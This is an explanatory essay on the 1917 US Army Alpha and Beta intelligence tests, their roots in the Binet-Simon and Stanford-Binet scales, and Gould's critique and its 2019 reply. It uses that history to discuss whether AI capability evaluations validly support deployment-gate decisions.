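# Using a test for a new decision: the US Army intelligence tests of 1917 and AI deployment gates

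## The Army tests, AI deployment gates and the meaning of validity

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, American psychologists already had a well-known intelligence test, a scale for examining schoolchildren one at a time. Within months they had adapted its methods for soldiers, and the Army went on to use the results in sorting recruits. Tests of artificial intelligence (AI) are now being put to a new use too. Researchers built many of them to follow scientific progress. ImageNet, a large collection of pictures to classify, served mainly to compare methods, and a training procedure that did better on it tended to produce better systems elsewhere too. Developers and lawmakers now want to use test scores to help decide whether a particular model may be released to the public.

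A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. In GPQA, for example, a model answers science questions, and its score is the share it gets right. A deployment gate is a rule under which the release of a model, or the safeguards it must carry, depends on evidence about its capabilities. For example, a developer might promise that if a model correctly answers more than 70 per cent of a set of questions about growing dangerous viruses, the company will not release it without filters that block such requests. The 70 per cent is the capability threshold, the level of ability above which the gate's restrictions apply. Developers' real safety policies are much more complicated. A gate can fail by passing a model that is too dangerous (a false clearance) or by stopping one that is not (a false block).

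According to Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, people already base high-stakes decisions about regulation, funding and deployment on questionable interpretations of test results. Its main criticism is of these interpretations, since even a good test can mislead if someone concludes more from the score than the test supports. Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than a century, and the Army tests are one of their largest cases.

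### What Binet and Simon built

The scale began with a commission that the French Minister of Public Instruction appointed in Paris in October 1904 to consider the schooling of children who could not keep up. Binet and Simon (1916) report in *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, the English translation of their papers, that the commission decided no child should be moved from an ordinary school to a special class without an examination showing that he could not benefit from ordinary teaching. The commission did not decide what the examiners should ask, so Alfred Binet, a psychologist, and Théodore Simon, a physician, set out to write the questions.

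Binet and Simon had reason to think the existing methods poor. Doctors judged children largely by general impression, and they disagreed with one another. One asylum physician described a child who arrived with four certificates, which called him in turn an imbecile, an idiot, feeble-minded and a degenerate. (These were technical terms at the time, though badly defined.) Binet and Simon also worried about children placed in a special class by mistake. They wrote that membership of such a class "can never be a mark of distinction", and that a child who did not belong there should not have it on his record.

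Binet and Simon's 1905 scale was a series of short tests in order of increasing difficulty. In the first, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In the fourth, the child had to tell a piece of chocolate from a cube of white wood. In later tests, the child had to put five small weights in order or answer questions that called for judgment. The examiner worked with one child in a quiet room and took at most twenty minutes, which left about two minutes for each test. The child had nothing to read or write, because Binet and Simon wanted to exclude the effects of schooling as far as they could.

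In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) claimed strikingly little for his scale, given the later history. The examination assessed only the child's condition on the day. It did not identify the cause of a child's backwardness or predict whether he would improve. Binet did not think the scale measured intelligence in the strict sense, because intellectual qualities cannot be added together as lengths can. It ranked children, which he considered enough for practical purposes, but he still wanted examiners to combine it with a medical examination and a check of school knowledge. He also expected parents to try to influence the result once something depended on it. Parents who wanted a place with free board and lodging might coach a child to seem slow, and those who wanted to avoid the special class would insist that the child understood everything.

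By 1908 Binet and Simon had grouped the tests by the age at which ordinary Paris children passed them, so that an examiner could state a child's level as an age. About 7 children in 100 lagged by two years, and Binet and Simon treated a lag of that size as grounds for asking whether something was wrong. Before placing a child in a special class, they also wanted to see a serious lag in schoolwork. One eleven-year-old, Germaine, was three years behind in her lessons, and a headmistress had refused to take her. She was barely a year behind on the scale, and they judged her intelligence normal.

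Binet and Simon were even more cautious about adults. They drew a line between normal and subnormal adults after studying twenty hospital inmates, all from the working class of the Paris region, and would not vouch for that line anywhere else. Yet in the same year they urged the French army to test recruits' intelligence before enlistment, and they took the idea to the Minister of War. The American Army's project was therefore not a simple betrayal of Binet. But he and Simon were also planning experiments on recruits, which suggests that they did not expect results from schoolchildren to be enough.

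### Terman's revision and the Army programme

Lewis Terman, a professor of education at Stanford University, published the best-known American version, soon called the Stanford–Binet, in 1916. In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, Terman (1916) said he wanted to repair the scale's known faults and give teachers, physicians and social workers a detailed guide to using it. His first concern was schools. According to surveys he cited, between a third and a half of American pupils were not moving up through the grades at the expected rate. He thought every failing child should have a mental examination, which would help the school tell poor ability from poor teaching or lack of interest.

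An examination took less than an hour. One examiner tested one child at a time, using groups of tests assigned to different ages. At the six-year level, the child counted thirteen pennies and found what was missing from a picture. At eight, he counted backwards from 20 and said how two things were alike, and at ten he had to spot the absurdity in a statement. The levels ran from three years up to "superior adult". The examiner scored each answer by written rules, and the passes added up to a mental age, the age at which the average child does equally well. Terman warned that a general acquaintance with the tests was no use, and that a teacher should expect to give twenty or thirty practice examinations, with the manual at hand, before relying on the results.

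He was much less strict about what the results meant. Binet had made no predictions about children's futures, but Terman wrote that about 2 per cent of schoolchildren would never pass the level of an average child of eleven or twelve. He recommended the scale for prisons, juvenile courts and the promotion of pupils, and he hoped it would help to stop the "feeble-minded" from having children. He also suggested that large firms hire a psychologist to weed out unfit applicants, citing a study of 150 homeless men in which at least 15 per cent tested as mentally deficient. That is weak support for the policy, because the study covered only men without work, and an employer needs to know how people with low scores do in the job, including those who do it well. Terman more or less conceded this when he wrote that psychologists would know what a score meant for an occupation once they had followed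 thousands of tested children into working life. The country was at war a year later, too soon for such a study to be completed.

Robert Yerkes, president of the American Psychological Association, brought the tests to the Army. His committee at first aimed to find and remove the "mentally incompetent", according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), but in May 1917 he concluded that examining recruits one by one was impractical. Yerkes (1918) reported in *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* that psychologists prepared the methods between April and August 1917, and that the Surgeon General, the head of the Army's medical service, then accepted some of them for trial. Most recruits therefore took new group tests instead of the Stanford–Binet. Those who read English took Army Alpha, and those who did not took Army Beta, which used pictures and mimed instructions.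 By 1 January 1919 the examiners had tested 1,726,000 men.

### Correlation, norms, criterion and cut-off

An invented example shows the standard form of Terman's missing study. Suppose a company gives five new employees a 20-question reading test. All five then take a course in clerical work that ends in an examination. They also spend a month driving a van, after which an instructor rates their driving.

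| Employee | Reading score (of 20) | Clerical mark (of 100) | Driving rating (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 50 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 5 |
| C | 12 | 55 | 9 |
| D | 14 | 70 | 5 |
| E | 16 | 75 | 8 |

A criterion is the outcome outside the test that the scores are meant to predict. The company has two possible criteria here, the clerical mark and the driving rating, and has to say which one it cares about.

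The correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together. To work it out, take each person's distance from the average on both measures, multiply the two distances, and add up the products. Then divide by a figure for how widely the scores spread, so that the answer cannot go beyond 1 or −1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

In this formula x is a person's reading score, y is the same person's result on the criterion, x̄ and ȳ are the averages, and Σ means "add up over everyone". For the clerical mark the sum is 120 and the divisor is √(40 × 430), or about 131, so r is about 0.91. Better readers mostly got better marks. For the driving rating the products cancel out and r is 0. (Five people are far too few to prove anything, of course. A real study would need many more.)

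Norms are a reference group's results, used to interpret a score. If the publisher gave this test to a thousand school-leavers and half scored below 12, C reads about as well as a typical school-leaver. The Stanford–Binet relied on norms of this kind; Terman charted the results of 905 unselected children aged 5 to 14. Norms show where a person stands within a group, but not whether that person can drive or will make a good clerk.

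The company still has to choose a cut-off, the score at which its decision changes. (The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, calls this a "cut score".) If 55 is a pass in the clerical examination, a cut-off of 12 on the reading test would turn away B, who passes, while a cut-off of 10 gets all five right. So a badly chosen cut-off can lead to wrong decisions even when the correlation is high. If a driving rating of 7 or more counts as good, every possible cut-off on the reading test gets at least two of the five drivers wrong, and so does hiring everybody without a test.

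### Support for each use

The company used the same reading test for drivers as for clerks, with the same questions and scoring, and the employees got the same scores. The test may measure reading very well, so it would be odd to call it a bad test, but the company has no reason to choose drivers by it.

Psychologists once defined validity as a test's "measuring what it's supposed to measure". Guilford Press' *Reliability and Validity* (2018), a textbook, explains why this definition is inadequate, using the example of a test of extroversion based on a loud voice. An employer who used it to pick telemarketers would probably have little success. The definition now standard in the United States comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement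 in Education have published together since 1966. The current edition is AERA's *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014). The three organisations are revising it and named the revision committee in June 2024.

Under the *Standards*, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score in a given way for a given use. Validation is the work of gathering and testing that evidence. Each intended use needs its own support, so nobody should speak of "the validity of the test" without saying what the test is for. Suppose a school uses a mathematics test to place pupils in their next course. Evidence that the test places them well does not justify using it to hold pupils back a year or to judge their teachers. Anyone who wants to use a score in a way that nobody has validated must give a rationale and, where necessary, collect new evidence.

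The words "where necessary" allow a new user to rely partly on evidence from similar tests and similar settings. How much more evidence the user needs is a matter of professional judgment, and higher stakes may call for stronger evidence. Even with a good correlation, the van company would have to ask whether an instructor's rating is a fair measure of driving, and whether the test's vocabulary is harder than the work requires, which could shut out people who drive perfectly well. A company with all its evidence in order may still decide not to use the test because of cost or fairness.

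The same reasoning applies to AI. In Stanford HAI's example, a model's accurate arithmetic is good evidence for using it as a calculator but poor evidence for calling it intelligent. A deployment gate involves the further claim that a model below the threshold is safe enough to release, which depends partly on what people will manage to do with it. The driving instructor could watch the drivers for a month, but a developer has to decide before the public has the model. The developer also hopes that the outcome it most wants to predict will never happen.

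Yerkes and his colleagues had to sort an army quickly, and they had a scale that worked tolerably well in schools. AI developers are in a similar position, with models to release and evaluations that were useful in research. What further evidence is needed when a test is used for a new decision?

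## Building group tests for soldiers from a scale for schoolchildren

Yerkes chaired the seven-member committee that adapted the tests. Its members included Terman and Henry Goddard, who had translated the Binet–Simon scale into English. They worked from May to July 1917 at Goddard's training school in Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for the "feeble-minded", according to an account by the scientist Stephen Jay Gould in New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests*. They had little to guide them besides their experience with children and with people in institutions. A colleague searched the psychological literature on military problems, but Yerkes (1919) wrote in *Report of the Psychology Committee of the National Research Council* that it was of no great practical importance.

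The psychologists first offered to examine recruits for "psychopathic tendencies, nervous instability, and inadequate self-control" as well as for low intelligence. They ended up with only intelligence tests. Between June and August they drafted and tried out a group test, called examination a, and a set of individual tests.

The official trial followed at four camps, Devens, Dix, Lee and Taylor, each with a staff of ten. Between 1 October and 1 December 1917, the staffs examined nearly 100,000 men, including draftees, officers and students in officer training. (Yerkes's later report dates the trial to November and December.) A medical officer inspected the work. About three-quarters of the regimental and company commanders who knew something of the ratings approved of them and wanted the testing to continue. This was a serious trial on the right population, but a commander's approval is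 weak evidence that a score is accurate. He may like a rating because it agrees with his own impression of a man, or because he no longer has to assess the man himself.

The Secretary of War approved testing for the whole Army on 19 January 1918, and the psychologists spent January and February revising their methods. Examination a became Alpha, while Beta was new, because the four camps had used no group test for men who could not read. So the official trial that persuaded the War Department did not cover the tests that most recruits went on to take. This matters less for Alpha, because the psychologists used the trial results to revise it, but the trial provides hardly any evidence about Beta.

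The new tests came into use on 27 April 1918. By then the examiners had tested about 140,000 men by the older methods, and Yerkes reported that they had tested 600,000 by 1 July. New examiners trained for at least two months, with 365 hours of instruction on the Army's testing needs, according to the Society for Military Psychology's *From the US Military to American Prisons*.

### The Stanford–Binet and Otis's group test

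Arthur Otis's group test shaped the form of Alpha more than the Stanford–Binet did. Otis had studied under Terman at Stanford and had seen that schools could not test large numbers of pupils one at a time, so he turned the scale into a test that a whole group could take together. This test became the basis of Alpha. Group testing changed what an examiner could find out. Terman's examiner heard each answer and could notice that a child was frightened or had misheard the question. In the Army, a man underlined a word, and a private serving as a scorer marked it right or wrong.

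Some of the tasks go back to Binet. Alpha's disarranged sentences adapt a type of question from the Binet–Simon scale, and Beta's incomplete pictures resemble the item in which Terman's six-year-olds had to find what was missing. Other tasks, such as following spoken directions and sorting words into synonyms and opposites, had been common in psychological laboratories for years. It is therefore easier to trace the format to Otis than to say who invented each kind of question. For the group tests, the Army psychologists gave up the Stanford–Binet's most distinctive feature, its grouping of tests by age. They used the Stanford–Binet itself only as one of several individual examinations.

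Most recruits never took the Stanford–Binet. Yerkes counted a little over 83,000 enlisted men who had an individual examination of any kind, about 5 per cent of all the men tested. Instead of the Stanford–Binet, examiners sometimes used a rival "point scale" that Yerkes had helped to devise, and for men without English they had a set of construction puzzles explained by gestures. They shortened all three examinations to save time. With so many recruits to test, they had little choice but to examine most of them in groups. A full camp staff could give the group tests to one or two thousand recruits a day, while ten examiners seeing eight men each would have managed 80.

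### Army Alpha

Up to about 200 men took Alpha at a time. The examiner read the instructions aloud and told everyone when to start and stop. *A Study of American Intelligence* (Brigham, 1923) reprints one of Alpha's five versions in full. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had helped to revise the tests, wrote the book to argue that races differ in intelligence, so his praise of the tests calls for some caution. He was frank about several of their faults, however.

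| Alpha subtest | Questions | Time allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Oral directions | 12 | 5 to 25 seconds each | Put a 2 in the second circle and a cross in the third |
| 2. Arithmetical problems | 20 | 5 minutes | How many squads of 8 can 48 men form? |
| 3. Practical judgment | 16 | 1½ minutes | Why do people make shoes of leather? (three answers to choose from) |
| 4. Synonym–antonym | 40 | 1½ minutes | Do "ancient" and "modern" mean the same or the opposite? |
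| 5. Disarranged sentences | 24 | 2 minutes | Put "trees in nests build birds" in order, then mark it true or false |
| 6. Number series | 20 | 3 minutes | Write the next two numbers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| 7. Analogies | 40 | 3 minutes | Finger is to hand as toe is to body, foot, skin or nail |
| 8. Information | 40 | 4 minutes | Denim is a dance, food, fabric or drink |

The eight subtests had 212 questions in total and took about 22 minutes of working time. A man got one point for each right answer. On questions with only two choices, the scorers subtracted his wrong answers from his right ones, so that guessing gained him nothing on average. They added the eight results and converted the total into a letter from A down to D−. A man who got 65 per cent on each subtest earned an A.

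Binet had tried to keep schooling out of his scale, but Alpha reintroduced it. Almost every subtest required fluent English, and the number series was the only hard one that did not. The information test also assumed familiarity with a particular kind of American life. Men had to know that Crisco is a food product, what the Brooklyn baseball team was called and which city made the Pierce Arrow car. Brigham replied to complaints about such questions that the average man got fewer than 15 of the 40 right, so nobody's grade depended on knowing about Crisco. That is a fair answer about any single question, but a man who had arrived from Sicily a few years earlier was at a disadvantage on most of them. Brigham himself thought this subtest would probably penalise women because it drew so heavily on sport and machinery.

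The psychologists also compared how well the subtests separated different groups, with some odd results. Practical judgment was the worst of the eight at telling officers from enlisted men, and the best at telling enlisted men from residents of two institutions for the feeble-minded. Brigham's explanation was that each question included one really silly answer, which acted as a trap. (One question asked what to do when somebody does you a favour, and a possible answer was to steal for him if he asked.)

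Alpha's disarranged sentences worked fairly well with officers but worst of all with the residents of institutions. Yet this kind of task had worked very well in Binet's scale. The Army version gave a man two minutes for 24 sentences and let him answer only true or false. The comparison does not show which of these changes made the task work less well, but its good record with children did not guarantee that it would work in its new form.

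### Army Beta

Early in 1918 the psychologists tried fifteen tests that needed no reading and kept seven. Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019), in *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test*, found clear forerunners in published research for only three of the seven. Cube analysis and the X–O series were entirely new. Beta was therefore much further from the Stanford–Binet than Alpha was, and less earlier research supported it.

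| Beta subtest | Items | Time allowed | What the man had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maze | 5 | 2 minutes | Trace a path through each maze |
| 2. Cube analysis | 16 | 2½ minutes | Count the cubes in a drawing, including hidden ones |
| 3. X–O series | 12 | 1¾ minutes | Continue a pattern of Xs and Os |
| 4. Digit–symbol | 90 | 2 minutes | Use a key to write the right symbol under each digit |
| 5. Number checking | 50 | 3 minutes | Put a cross beside each pair of identical numbers |
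| 6. Picture completion | 20 | 3 minutes | Draw the missing part, such as a pig's tail |
| 7. Geometrical construction | 10 | 2½ minutes | Draw lines in a square to show how given pieces fill it |

The men had under 17 minutes of working time, and the highest possible score was 118. An examiner stood on a platform in front of a blackboard with samples of each task. A demonstrator, who never spoke, stood beside him and did on the board what the men were to do on paper. In the second sample maze he deliberately crossed a line, and the examiner shook his head vigorously and made him go back. Orderlies then walked among the men and urged them on. According to Brigham, the orderlies used only a few expressions, such as "Good", "Hurry up", "Do it" and "Fix it". Warne and colleagues found that the rules also let them give brief help in foreign languages, including Russian and Italian. How often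 they gave it must have depended on who was available.

The picture completion and digit–symbol tests spread the men's scores out well, but the maze and cube tests were too easy. The psychologists could not make sense of the scores on the X–O series and conceded in their report that it "defies interpretation".

### What changed and what the psychologists tried out

The Army tests differed from a Stanford–Binet examination in a school in almost every way. The test-taker was a grown man, often newly conscripted. He sat in a crowd and worked with a pencil against the clock instead of talking to an examiner. His result was a letter grade, which went to the Army to help it decide where to place him.

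The tests' purpose also began to change during the 1917 trial, when officers asked for help with decisions unrelated to removing men of very low intelligence. *Mental Tests In Industry* (Yerkes, 1919) includes finding men for advancement, choosing men for technical schools and forming units of even ability among the tests' uses. By the reasoning of the modern *Standards*, each of these uses needed its own support. How scores related to soldiers' later performance was a separate question from whether the men could follow the test.

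The psychologists did a good deal of work with soldiers on the test itself. In the first camps, the men had great trouble with the number series, whose instructions explained that each number was "gotten in a certain way from the numbers coming before it". The revised version had four worked samples instead of two, and the examiner read them out slowly, with long pauses. For Beta, the psychologists dropped some subtests because too many men scored zero. They also cut the time limit for each subtest by between 15 seconds and 2 minutes after finding that literate men did better on Beta than on Alpha.

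They also tested Alpha's time limits, in one experiment by giving 475 men double time. The average on arithmetic rose from 8.00 to 9.16 and the average on analogies from 8.60 to 12.46, but the men's order hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.967 between total scores at single and double time. Brigham took this as proof that Alpha did not penalise the slow but accurate man. It is good evidence, though less conclusive than he thought. The double-time score apparently included the answers from the first half of the time, which would have raised the correlation, and even a high correlation across a large group is compatible with a few men gaining a great deal. An experiment on Alpha also could not settle the time limits for Beta, whose examinees first had to work out the task from gestures.

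The psychologists tried out the instructions, difficulty and timing on the people who would take the tests, which is more than short accounts usually credit them with. But they could not isolate the effect of each change. If a farm labourer did badly, the cause might be low ability, poor reading, the time pressure or the strangeness of the occasion, and his officer could not tell which from a single letter grade.

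### Sorting, retesting and scores of zero

The psychologists planned to address some of these problems by retesting doubtful cases with another method. Men who spoke and read English took Alpha, and the rest went straight to Beta. Anyone who did badly on Alpha was to take Beta, and anyone who did badly on Beta was to be examined individually. The plan was sensible because it gave the most attention to the men with the lowest scores, and an examiner working with one man could see whether he had understood.

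In practice, the first step varied from camp to camp and sometimes from week to week. Examiners usually asked whether a man could read a newspaper and write a letter home, but some camps also required a certain number of years at school. A man who took Alpha in one camp might therefore have taken Beta in another. Brigham reported that 386,196 of 1,552,256 men, or 24.9 per cent, were sent to Beta. Many people had treated this figure as the illiteracy rate, and he warned readers not to. The group also included men who read well in another language and some whom the examiners had sent to the wrong room. Warne and colleagues report that more men, 483,469, took Beta. The difference is probably because about a fifth of Beta examinees had already taken Alpha.

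The examiners often lacked the time to complete the later steps. Brigham admitted that they could not call back every man who should have had an individual examination, and that some men kept an Alpha grade when they should have had a Beta grade. He believed that most men eventually got the right test, but he gave no count of those who did not. The omissions mattered because men who failed Alpha often did much better on Beta. A poor reader who was not called back kept a low letter grade that mainly reflected how well he read. According to Warne and colleagues, the Army did not remove men from service because of these scores alone, but a low score could sometimes keep a man from being promoted.

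The retests were also the only good way to interpret a zero. A man might score zero on the digit–symbol test because he understood the task but could not match symbols to numbers, or because he never grasped that he was supposed to copy the symbols from the key. The Army psychologists wrote that the test alone could not show why somebody had scored so low. On a test with two choices, a zero could also come from guessing. A man who marked all 40 pairs of words as "same" would get 20 right and 20 wrong, and score 0.

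Brigham reported that of 1,047 men born in English-speaking countries who took both group tests, 284 (27 per cent) scored zero on Alpha's analogies and 244 (23 per cent) scored zero on its number series. On synonyms, 393 scored zero or one. Some of these men were illiterate and would normally have gone to Beta, but others could read and still did not understand what to do. Brigham was inclined to count this as low intelligence, on the grounds that understanding the task took intelligence. One reason to doubt this is that the psychologists had reduced confusion over the number series by rewriting the instructions, so at least part of the earlier trouble lay in the wording. A Dr. Wells, apparently F. Lyman Wells of the original committee, later told The Harvard Crimson that Alpha "should be applied only to the upper fourth of the population".

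The same 1,047 men did much better on Beta. Only 19 scored zero on the maze, 54 on the cubes and 12 on picture completion.

### Gould's criticism and the 2019 reply

Gould, a Harvard palaeontologist, attacked Beta in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a popular book about prejudice in the measurement of intelligence. He objected to its content, the conditions in the testing rooms and the time limits, and he thought it "ludicrous" to believe that Beta measured intelligence at all. Warne and colleagues re-examined the records and repeated an experiment Gould had done with his students. They acknowledged starting with a favourable view of the Army psychologists and a low opinion of Gould's book. Both sides rely heavily on the psychologists' own official report, the 890-page *Psychological examining in the United States army* (1921), which Yerkes edited.

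Gould argued that recruits had not understood the instructions, mainly because "vast numbers of men" scored zero. Warne and colleagues calculated that the share of zeros on Beta's subtests ranged from about 0.6 per cent on picture completion to 9.7 per cent on geometrical construction, with an average of 5.1 per cent. (Brigham's count of 12 men would make the lowest figure 1.1 per cent, but the difference matters little here.) They also found that 4.0 per cent of Beta examinees had total scores below 10 out of 118, and 2.6 per cent had scores below 5. Gould clearly exaggerated. He was also wrong to suggest that the Army had given men negative scores, which were used only in statistical tables to put the different tests on one scale.

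But the subtest figures come from men who were literate enough to take Alpha, as Warne and colleagues acknowledge, and Beta was meant for men who were not. The official report gives no subtest figures for a more typical group. The total scores are better evidence, and they make it unlikely that most men were confused throughout the test. They do not show that most men understood all seven subtests, because someone could score more than 10 points by tracing the mazes and completing a few pictures without understanding the other subtests.

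Gould also described many Beta examinees as recent immigrants who spoke no English. Warne and colleagues estimate that 60 to 65 per cent were not immigrants, and that only 10 to 12 per cent had been in the country for less than five years. Gould's description misrepresents the typical examinee, although 10 per cent of the 483,469 Beta examinees is still more than 48,000 men. The reply adds that, among men with an eighth-grade education, the median Beta score was only 1.9 points higher for the native-born than for the foreign-born, and that among men who had stopped at fourth grade the foreign-born did slightly better. This is evidence against a large language handicap, but it does not rule out a smaller one, since an immigrant with four years of schooling may have left because his village offered no more, while an American with four years was more likely to have struggled in school.

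Gould made fun of the pictures missing a pig's tail, a tennis net and a phonograph horn. Warne and colleagues answer that a farm boy who could not read would certainly know what a pig looks like, and that nobody can judge a question reliably by looking at it. Both points are reasonable, but neither deals with the tennis net. Later in the article, they concede part of Gould's case by saying that Beta's subtests, except picture completion, need little cultural knowledge.

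Gould was right that conditions were often poor. Some men took the tests in mess halls and storage buildings, and some sat on the floor. But he misattributed his best quotation, a complaint from Camp Hancock in Georgia that the room was too full and that men at the back could not hear the instructions. He credited it to the camp's chief tester, but it came from one of fourteen commanding officers whose opinions the camp's commander had collected. The other thirteen opinions were favourable. The complaint may still have been accurate, because those officers said that they found the ratings useful, which does not show that men at the back could hear. Warne and colleagues also accept Gould's point that Beta examinees learned almost nothing about the purpose of the test, whereas Alpha examinees heard that nobody expected a perfect score. They reject his claim that most of the men must have been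 terrified or confused, because he had no evidence about how they felt.

Gould based his argument about time limits on an experiment. He gave Beta to 53 Harvard students, and only 12 finished the digit–symbol test and 18 the number checking, though 31 still earned an A. The psychologists would not have been surprised that so few finished. They set the limits on Alpha so that no more than about 5 per cent of an ordinary group would finish, because a test that everyone completes cannot rank the people at the top. The experiment shows that Beta was fast, which nobody disputed, but Harvard students are a poor guide to how much time a man needed if he had never held a pencil.

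Warne and colleagues repeated Gould's test with psychology students at a university that admits all applicants, of whom 205 completed every subtest. They explained the tasks with a video based on the original script, and they registered their analysis plan after collecting the results but before analysing them. They expected their students to score at least as high as Gould's, but only 14 per cent got an A, compared with 58 per cent at Harvard, and more than half got a C of some kind. They also predicted that similar shares of the two groups would finish each subtest. They counted this prediction as supported, which is generous, because the shares were similar on only two of the seven subtests. On the other five, the groups differed in both directions, so the results show no sign that Gould rigged his version.

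The remaining predictions concerned whether Beta measures intelligence. If it does, people who do well on one subtest should tend to do well on the others, and one general ability should explain most of the correlation between subtests. All 21 correlations between subtests were positive, though a few were too small to distinguish from zero. A model with a single general ability fitted the students' scores as well as one that treated the subtests with written numbers as measuring a separate skill. The results were similar for two groups of wartime examinees, of 693 and 1,102 men. The students' total scores correlated at 0.379 with their self-reported results on the ACT, a college admissions test, and at 0.143 with their self-reported college grades.

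These are modest results, and the scores were not very consistent. The total score reached only 0.489 on a common index of how well the parts of a test agree, where 1 is the maximum. The wartime evidence is stronger. Beta correlated 0.811 with Alpha and 0.727 with the Stanford–Binet, which is very hard to reconcile with Gould's view that it measured nothing deserving the name of intelligence. His objection to talk of inborn ability was better supported. In a shorter account of the tests published in 1920, the psychologists claimed in three places that the tests measured "innate intelligence", although elsewhere they recognised the effects of schooling and poor health.

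The strong correlations are the best evidence for Beta, but they come largely from men who could have been tested without it. Only men who took both Alpha and Beta could contribute to the figure of 0.811, and the Stanford–Binet required spoken English. For an Italian labourer who had never been to school, the psychologists could rely on their trials of the instructions, which included men with little education or English, and on the individual examination if he was recalled for one. Warne and colleagues suggest giving Beta to people whose schooling and English are closer to those of the original examinees, which would test Gould's complaint much better than another sample of students.

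## Scoring adults in years of mental age

Officers in the camps saw a letter grade for each man. After the war, the Army psychologists also reported the average score of the white draft (conscripts the Army classed as white) as a mental age of about 13 years. Many readers took this to mean that the average American had the mind of a thirteen-year-old. Years are an appealing unit because everybody has some idea of what a thirteen-year-old is like. (Some evaluators now score AI models in hours of human work, an equally familiar unit.) But the unit came from the Stanford–Binet, and it suited adults worse than anything else the Army psychologists took from that scale.

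### How the scale worked for children

Binet put each test at the age where about two-thirds to three-quarters of ordinary children passed it. Terman found that many of the tests were a year or two out of place, so the average five-year-old tested at nearly six and the average twelve-year-old at about eleven. In his own revision, he checked the placement of the tests by the mental ages they produced. If ten-year-olds scored above ten on average, he could move an easy test down to a younger level or require more right answers for a pass. He needed three rounds of scoring and rearranging before the average mental age at every age from 4 to 14 was close to the children's real age, and only 19 of Binet's 54 tests kept their old places.

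Terman had shifted the tests until the average ten-year-old scored ten. This is a sensible way to build a scale for children, but a mental age then has no meaning apart from the scale and the children used to set it. Brigham pointed out that one person might have a mental age of 13 on the Stanford–Binet, 12 on one of Goddard's versions and 11 on another. Binet and Simon, who made modest claims for their scale, had preferred the term "mental level", according to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War*.

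The examiner worked out a mental age by adding up months. Each level from three to ten had six tests worth two months apiece, which made a full year. The scale had no levels for eleven or thirteen, so the eight tests at twelve counted for three months each and the six tests at fourteen for four months each. Brigham gives an example of somebody who passed everything at the nine-year level and some of the tests above it:

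| Level | Tests passed | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | All | 9 years |
| 10 | 5 of 6 | 10 months |
| 12 | 4 of 8 | 12 months |
| 14 | 2 of 6 | 8 months |
| Adult levels | None | 0 |

The extra credits come to 30 months, so the mental age is 11½. Someone else could reach the same total by passing a different set of tests.

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the mental age divided by the real age, usually multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old with a mental age of 11½ has an IQ of 115, and a fourteen-year-old with the same mental age has an IQ of 82. Psychologists wanted a ratio because a year's lag is more serious in a younger child. In *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale*, Terman, Lyman and colleagues treated a one-year lag at age six as equal to a two-year lag at age twelve.

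### The children and adults behind the norms

For the main study, Terman chose schools in communities of average social status. His examiners tested every pupil within two months of a birthday, regardless of grade. He excluded the foreign-born children, leaving about 1,000 pupils, with 80 to 120 at each age from 5 to 14. The examiners trained for half a year, and Terman scored all the records himself to keep the standard consistent.

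Terman and colleagues also compared the children's IQs with their teachers' opinions. IQ correlated at 0.45 with the quality of a child's schoolwork and at 0.48 with the teacher's estimate of the child's intelligence. In some of the comparisons, the test and the teacher differed by two steps on a five-step scale in about one case in ten. The researchers examined these cases and decided that the test was right in practically all of them. They said that teachers forgot to allow for age, and would rate as average a much older child who was coping with the work of a low grade. This is plausible, but if every disagreement is blamed on the teacher, her opinion cannot count as evidence against the test. The researchers had better evidence that the scores were stable. When they retested 18 children after two to four years, no child's IQ had changed by more than 8 points.

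This was careful work for its time, and it supported the use of the scale in schools. The levels for adults had much less behind them. Pupils over 14 who were still in the elementary grades were mostly those who had fallen behind, so Terman had to look elsewhere. He used 30 business men, 150 "migrating" unemployed men, 150 adolescent delinquents and 50 high-school students. Brigham later listed the same four groups with the same numbers. (The journal report by Terman and colleagues has 40 high-school students, and neither version quite adds up to the 400 adults that both mention.)

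Nobody had chosen the people in Terman's sample to represent adults in general, and nearly four-fifths of them were unemployed or delinquent. His chart of the "average adult" level covered only 62 people, the business men and the 32 high-school students who were over 16, at a time when most American adults had never finished high school. Terman called the middle of the chart, a mental age of 15 to 17, "average adult", and he called people between 13 and 15 "inferior adults". He noted that the business men had had almost no schooling but did as well as the students, which he took as a sign that the tests did not depend on education. But men who succeed in business with so little schooling may well be cleverer than most.

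A year of mental age also meant something different for adults than for children. Each of the six tests for average adults added five months to a person's mental age, and each of the six for superior adults added six months. Someone who passed everything therefore had a mental age of 19½, but Terman had no group of nineteen-year-olds who averaged that score.

### From Alpha and Beta scores to 13.14

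Alpha and Beta gave scores in points, which the psychologists had to convert into years of mental age. They could do this because some men had taken more than one kind of test. Of the 1,047 men in the special group that took both Alpha and Beta, 653 also took the Stanford–Binet. Their mental ages ran from 5 to 19, with a median of 13. As an invented example, if the men who scored about 60 on Alpha had an average mental age of 13, then 60 points would count as 13 years for everyone else. The statisticians put all the subtests and the Stanford–Binet on one combined scale. Brigham compared the conversion of Alpha scores with changing pounds into dollars.

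Converting a Beta score to a mental age was less exact than converting pounds to dollars, because two men with the same score could have quite different mental ages. Given the correlation of 0.727 between Beta and the Stanford–Binet, and mental ages as widely spread as those of the 653 men, a mental age worked out from a Beta score would typically have been wrong by about two years. This made the conversion poor for judging one man. It was fairly good for estimating the average of a large group, where such errors mostly cancel out, provided that the men who took both tests were reasonably like the rest.

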